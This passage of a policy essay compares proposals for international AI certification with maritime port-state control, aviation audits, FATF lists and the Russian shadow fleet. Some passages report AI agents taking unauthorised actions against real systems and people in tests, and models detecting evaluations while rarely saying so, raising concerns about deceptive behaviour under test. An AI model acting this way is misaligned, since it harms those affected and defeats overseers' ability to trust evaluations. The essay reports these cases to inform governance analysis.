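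Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. They also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they give no such figure for shipping. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the improvement in aviation, and a country can follow FATF's recommendations without reducing money laundering, whose extent, they note, is hard to measure. Their better evidence is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which compares many agreements. Although the study's overall conclusion is negative, Trager and colleagues cite it for the finding that agreements with enforcement through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their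 aims.

Both bodies are nevertheless closer models for the IAIO than the IMO is. By January 2025, ICAO's safety audits and related activities had covered 187 member states. ICAO scores each state by the percentage of applicable audit questions answered satisfactorily, and it shares the details of any "significant safety concern" with all its members so that they can act. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. This is close to the conditional market access that the AI proposal needs, because airlines can lose access over their regulator's failings.

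FATF, unlike the IMO, regularly changes its public verdicts on states. In June 2026 it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to its "grey list" and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). Iran and North Korea remained on its "black list". States on the grey list have committed to fixing their weaknesses by agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026).

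### The case against an inspectorate like the IAEA

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority for advanced AI modelled on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues object mainly that its inspectors would learn too much. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an evaluator may need to know how the firm trained it, and that knowledge could help a rival firm or government build a similar one. States are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under the IAIO plan, domestic regulators would act as a "firewall" between the firms and the international body by dealing with the firms themselves.

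Domestic regulators could also act faster. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers argue over the response, while a national regulator can act against a firm directly. The authors add that under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, and they think this arrangement would be harder to reproduce for AI.

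Trager and colleagues concede that the firewall would let some information through, because whoever sets the standards needs some knowledge of the frontier. A limit on training computation, for example, becomes too loose when better algorithms let a firm do more with the same amount. To protect such information, the IAIO could use non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for a few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with national intelligence. It could also accept a state's recommended standard without hearing the technical reasons. They expect these measures to help but not fully solve the problem.

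The firewall also limits what the IAIO learns about firms, so it must rely more on what their governments tell it. The panels that judged states' training systems from documents had the same weakness. The proposal offers a partial remedy: the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are, which would give it some independent evidence of whether a state was following the rules.

Belfield prefers a body closer to the IAEA that would monitor firms and facilities, such as large computing clusters, whereas the IAIO would certify jurisdictions. Belfield treats this as a difference of degree, and the two are closer because the IAIO would also monitor firms on request. Unlike the IMO, ICAO and FATF, the IAEA has a non-proliferation treaty behind it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

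Belfield proposes an equivalent for AI, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that met the new agency's standards could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Few countries make these chips and the equipment to produce them, so a small group could run the agreement. Belfield admits that it would encourage smuggling and that excluded states might resent it. It would also take time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments didn't agree on its model inspection rules until the early 1970s.

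The agreement would make central the export controls that Trager and colleagues leave optional. These controls would matter most for a state with little interest in selling AI abroad. An import ban would barely affect such a state, but without chips it would struggle to train frontier models. The maritime system has no equivalent to these controls. A port can turn away a substandard ship, but the IMO's treaties do not stop a shipyard from building another for an owner who registers it with a lax flag state.

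## Where AI differs from shipping: the comparison tested, 2023 to 2026

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, counts the IMO among the institutions AI governance can learn from. It credits the IMO and ICAO with common standards, continuous oversight and compliance audits. But it warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI's risks spread further and have less clear boundaries. Governments also take years to negotiate rules, while AI models change within months.

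This is easy to accept but settles little, since Trager and colleagues did not propose copying the shipping system. Microsoft argued more usefully in 2024 that the functions of governance matter more than the choice of analogy. Port states can stop a ship at the border, find out where it comes from, judge it against known rules and make exclusion expensive. The system fails when owners can do without those ports. Each of these points applies differently to AI.

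### Models do not have to enter a port

A ship with cargo for Rotterdam has to go to Rotterdam, where inspectors can board and hold it. A model in another country can serve Dutch users over the internet. If its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Officials have no obvious point at which they could stop the model.

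Much of the AI industry does have a physical or commercial presence, though. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of advanced chips, which officials can find and count. Companies that sell access to models need paying customers, and most corporate customers have an address, a bank account and a business to protect.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, make a similar case for "deployer states", whose businesses build products on models developed elsewhere. They expect these businesses to include many small and medium-sized firms, all within reach of local courts, so a state can enforce its rules on them without foreign help. Firms that follow the rules would also have a reason to act against competitors that do not.

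This answer works well for a hospital or a bank, which could lose its licence, but poorly for someone without one who downloads a model to misuse it.

A model can also do damage before anyone imports it. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A check at the point of sale comes too late to prevent this. Only the state where the developer trains and tests the model can supervise that work directly, and in shipping direct supervision is the flag state's job.

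### A product can hide its model

A merchant ship carries registration papers, safety certificates and an IMO number that stays with the hull when the name, owner or flag changes. If the papers look wrong, the flag state can confirm whether they are genuine. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala*, which was flying Djibouti's flag, although Djibouti's authorities said it was not on their register. The case appears in *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a 2025 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

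Unlike a ship, software has no physical body, so a company can build a product on one model and switch to another overnight without telling anyone. It can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and the new model may carry no record of where its abilities came from. The import rule in the 2023 proposal depends on that record.

Paperwork could fill part of the gap. A state could require sellers to name the models in their products, and a certified developer could confirm that a seller is its customer, much as a registry confirms a flag. Cloud providers' records would provide another check. Business buyers also have reason to want this information because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, they gain from well-vetted models and from sharing liability with developers.

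Such rules would probably deter respectable sellers and catch careless ones. They would do little about distilled models or downloaded ones that the seller has altered and renamed, since the original developer may never learn of them. Hundreds of ships still sail under false flags, even though ships are much easier to trace than models.

### The main producers are also the largest markets

Port state control works partly because the big open registries have little economic weight of their own. Liberia and the Marshall Islands would lose most of their customers if Europe, the United States and Japan turned away ships flying their flags. But most leading AI models come from the United States and China, which are also huge markets. Neither is likely to rewrite its laws to keep selling to a smaller market such as Brazil.

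Hacker and colleagues accept that few states can enforce their rules on foreign developers. They argue that deployer states can influence those developers only by acting together, above all through technical standards. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Most standards bodies give each country's delegation one vote, so a small country may achieve more there than by passing a law it can't enforce against developers in California.

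Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over how far such rules affect AI models sold elsewhere. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety documents only for Europe, which costs little because the expensive part is building the model. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so separate versions would cost too much and the European standard becomes the global one for companies that sign. The answer probably depends on the rule. A duty to publish a risk assessment can have no effect outside Europe, but a developer that has removed dangerous knowledge from a model has little reason to put it back for other customers. Shipping is similar, in that owners can send their good ships to strict ports and their bad ones elsewhere, but a hull repaired to meet Rotterdam's requirements is still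 repaired when the ship sails to other ports.

The imbalance of power matters less for regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer moves to a country with weaker rules. If the United States and China both joined a certification system, a small state that attracted developers with light regulation would depend on American and Chinese markets, much as Liberia depends on foreign ports. Moving a frontier developer is also harder than reflagging a ship, which an owner can do in days, because a large data centre needs chips, electricity and a long time to build. A developer could rent computing power abroad instead, but the 2023 proposal would also license data centres.

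Certification could therefore plausibly stop small AI havens from forming, but it would have much less influence over the two countries that matter most. If either stayed out, the members would have to give up some of the best models to enforce their rule, and many would surely look for an exception.

### Inspectors have no settled test for a model

A treaty requires a ship's lifeboat engine to start, and a port inspector can check that it does. No comparable test can establish that a frontier model is safe. The best outside reviews so far have relied on the developer's cooperation. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

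In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's broader claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting on aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

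Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under the 2023 proposal, national regulators would keep such details from the IAIO, which might have judged the monitoring too favourably if it saw only the public version.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 80% and 96% figures measure different things. A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, but an evaluator cannot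 easily confirm this. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) warns that such awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations", since a deceptive model could behave well under test and differently afterwards. A ship's crew can also tidy up for an inspector, but they cannot make a corroded hull sound just for the inspection.

A body that certifies states could avoid some of this difficulty by examining their institutions, which auditors know how to do. It could check whether a country has a licensing law, a competent regulator, a duty to report incidents and the power to stop a release. The standards could also improve with use, as those for seafarers' training did. But the certificate, much like the White List, would show only that a regulator exists and follows its procedures. The regulator would still have no reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

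Few countries today would pass even an audit of institutions. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

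The study does not cover the United States or China, whose regulators the IAIO would most need to assess. For the countries it does cover, the study suggests that certification is premature. Governments had agreed on treaties with fairly definite requirements before port states began enforcing them together in 1982. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

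### The shadow fleet and a parallel market for AI

At the end of 2022 the G7 countries and their partners imposed a price cap on Russian crude oil. Western companies could ship or insure the oil only if it sold at or below the cap. Russia turned to ageing tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance, as Iran and North Korea had done for years.

Estimates of the fleet's size depend on what they include. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, cites the insurer Allianz's estimate of about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's tanker fleet. Insurance Journal's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026) puts the number of tankers carrying Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil at almost 1,500. The fleet is no longer marginal. In September 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude, according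 to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Now Sails Under Its Own Flag* (2026).

Port inspections have little effect on these ships because they typically deliver to buyers who do not object to them and avoid waters where a foreign state could stop them. Strict flag states can do little either. When Liberia struck off tankers belonging to the Russian state company Sovcomflot, Gabon's registry, which was run by a private company in the United Arab Emirates, quickly took them. Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its register since 2019, but RUSI found that smaller registries easily absorb ships that others expel.

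Other ships have no genuine flag. Fraudsters build convincing websites for fake registries and issue forged certificates, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). Some ships have claimed the nationality of countries that do not run an international registry. The IMO's latest count is 587 falsely flagged ships, up from 529 in April (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026).

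The IMO's figure includes ships with no connection to Russian oil. False flags at first spread quickly in Russia's shadow fleet. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), by CREA, a research centre that tracks Russian energy exports, counted 90 vessels flying them in September 2025, six times as many as in December 2024. FleetLeaks has since reported a fall from 120 such vessels to 48.

The fall is not good news, because many of these tankers have moved to Russia's own flag. A falsely flagged ship is stateless, so no government protects it. Foreign warships may board a ship on the high seas if they have reasonable grounds to suspect it is stateless, as an EU naval force did with the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* links the move to rising detentions and to other registries refusing these tankers. Since the start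 of 2025, 107 tankers have joined the Russian register, enlarging it by 36%, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian flag* (2026). Russian warships have begun to escort tankers past European coasts.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the debate about open registries has therefore focused on the wrong question, whether small states are able to control foreign-owned ships. The Marshall Islands has shown that they can be, which critics used to doubt. The newer problem is "flags of deceit", states that knowingly shelter the shadow fleet and are unwilling to control it. The article proposes that other states may refuse to recognise such a state's exclusive authority over its ships, even though the ships keep their nationality. This argument has to overcome the *Saiga* judgment, and it would often be hard to prove that a government is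 unwilling and not just careless.

The distinction matters for the IMO, whose main tools are advice, training and audits. In April 2026 its Legal Committee approved guidelines on how to run a registry, verify owners, check ships' identities and share information. Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* (2026) notes that no binding international framework governs ship registration. The guidelines should help a registry that wants to keep bad ships out, but a registry that profits from such ships can ignore them. RUSI instead proposes that FATF examine registries when it assesses countries, because being on its grey list can do real damage to a country's economy. FATF's rules cover only UN sanctions, which do not include the measures against Russian oil, though RUSI expects better ownership checks to help enforce those too.

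A ban on uncertified AI could create a similar parallel market. Developers in excluded states would sell to one another and to buyers who cared more about price or performance than certificates. Some would disguise where their models came from. Technical assistance from the IAIO would help a government that lacked skilled regulators, but not one that had decided to profit from weak regulation. Such a market would also be harder to watch, because tankers leaving the Baltic have to pass through the Danish straits, while a model can serve customers in another uncertified state without passing through a comparable chokepoint.

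The comparison is limited because the shadow fleet grew out of sanctions, not port inspections. An inspector releases a detained ship once the owner repairs it, so most owners have a reason to stay in the system. Sanctions apply however well the owner maintains the ship, which removes much of the reason to maintain it. An import ban based on a developer's home country would work more like sanctions. Ports inspect ships from non-party states more closely, and an AI version of this practice would let a careful developer in an uncertified state earn market access. It would require reliable model tests, which nobody has yet.

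### What governments had in place by late 2026

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing measure to port state control. It covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based, adds duties for those that pose systemic risks, and is enforced for these models by a central AI Office. Its requirements apply to the model and its developer, not the developer's government, so a careful company from a badly regulated country can still sell in Europe. The Act's practical force is less certain. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

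American policy looks more like a flag state supervising its own fleet. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to certain countries. It judges those countries by the threat they pose to American security, not by how well they regulate AI, and it can change the restrictions alone.

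None of these measures certifies a state's regulation of AI. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Independent oversight could include audits of national regulators, but governments would first have to agree on what the auditors should look for, a step that took the IMO from 1978 to 1995 for seafarers' training.
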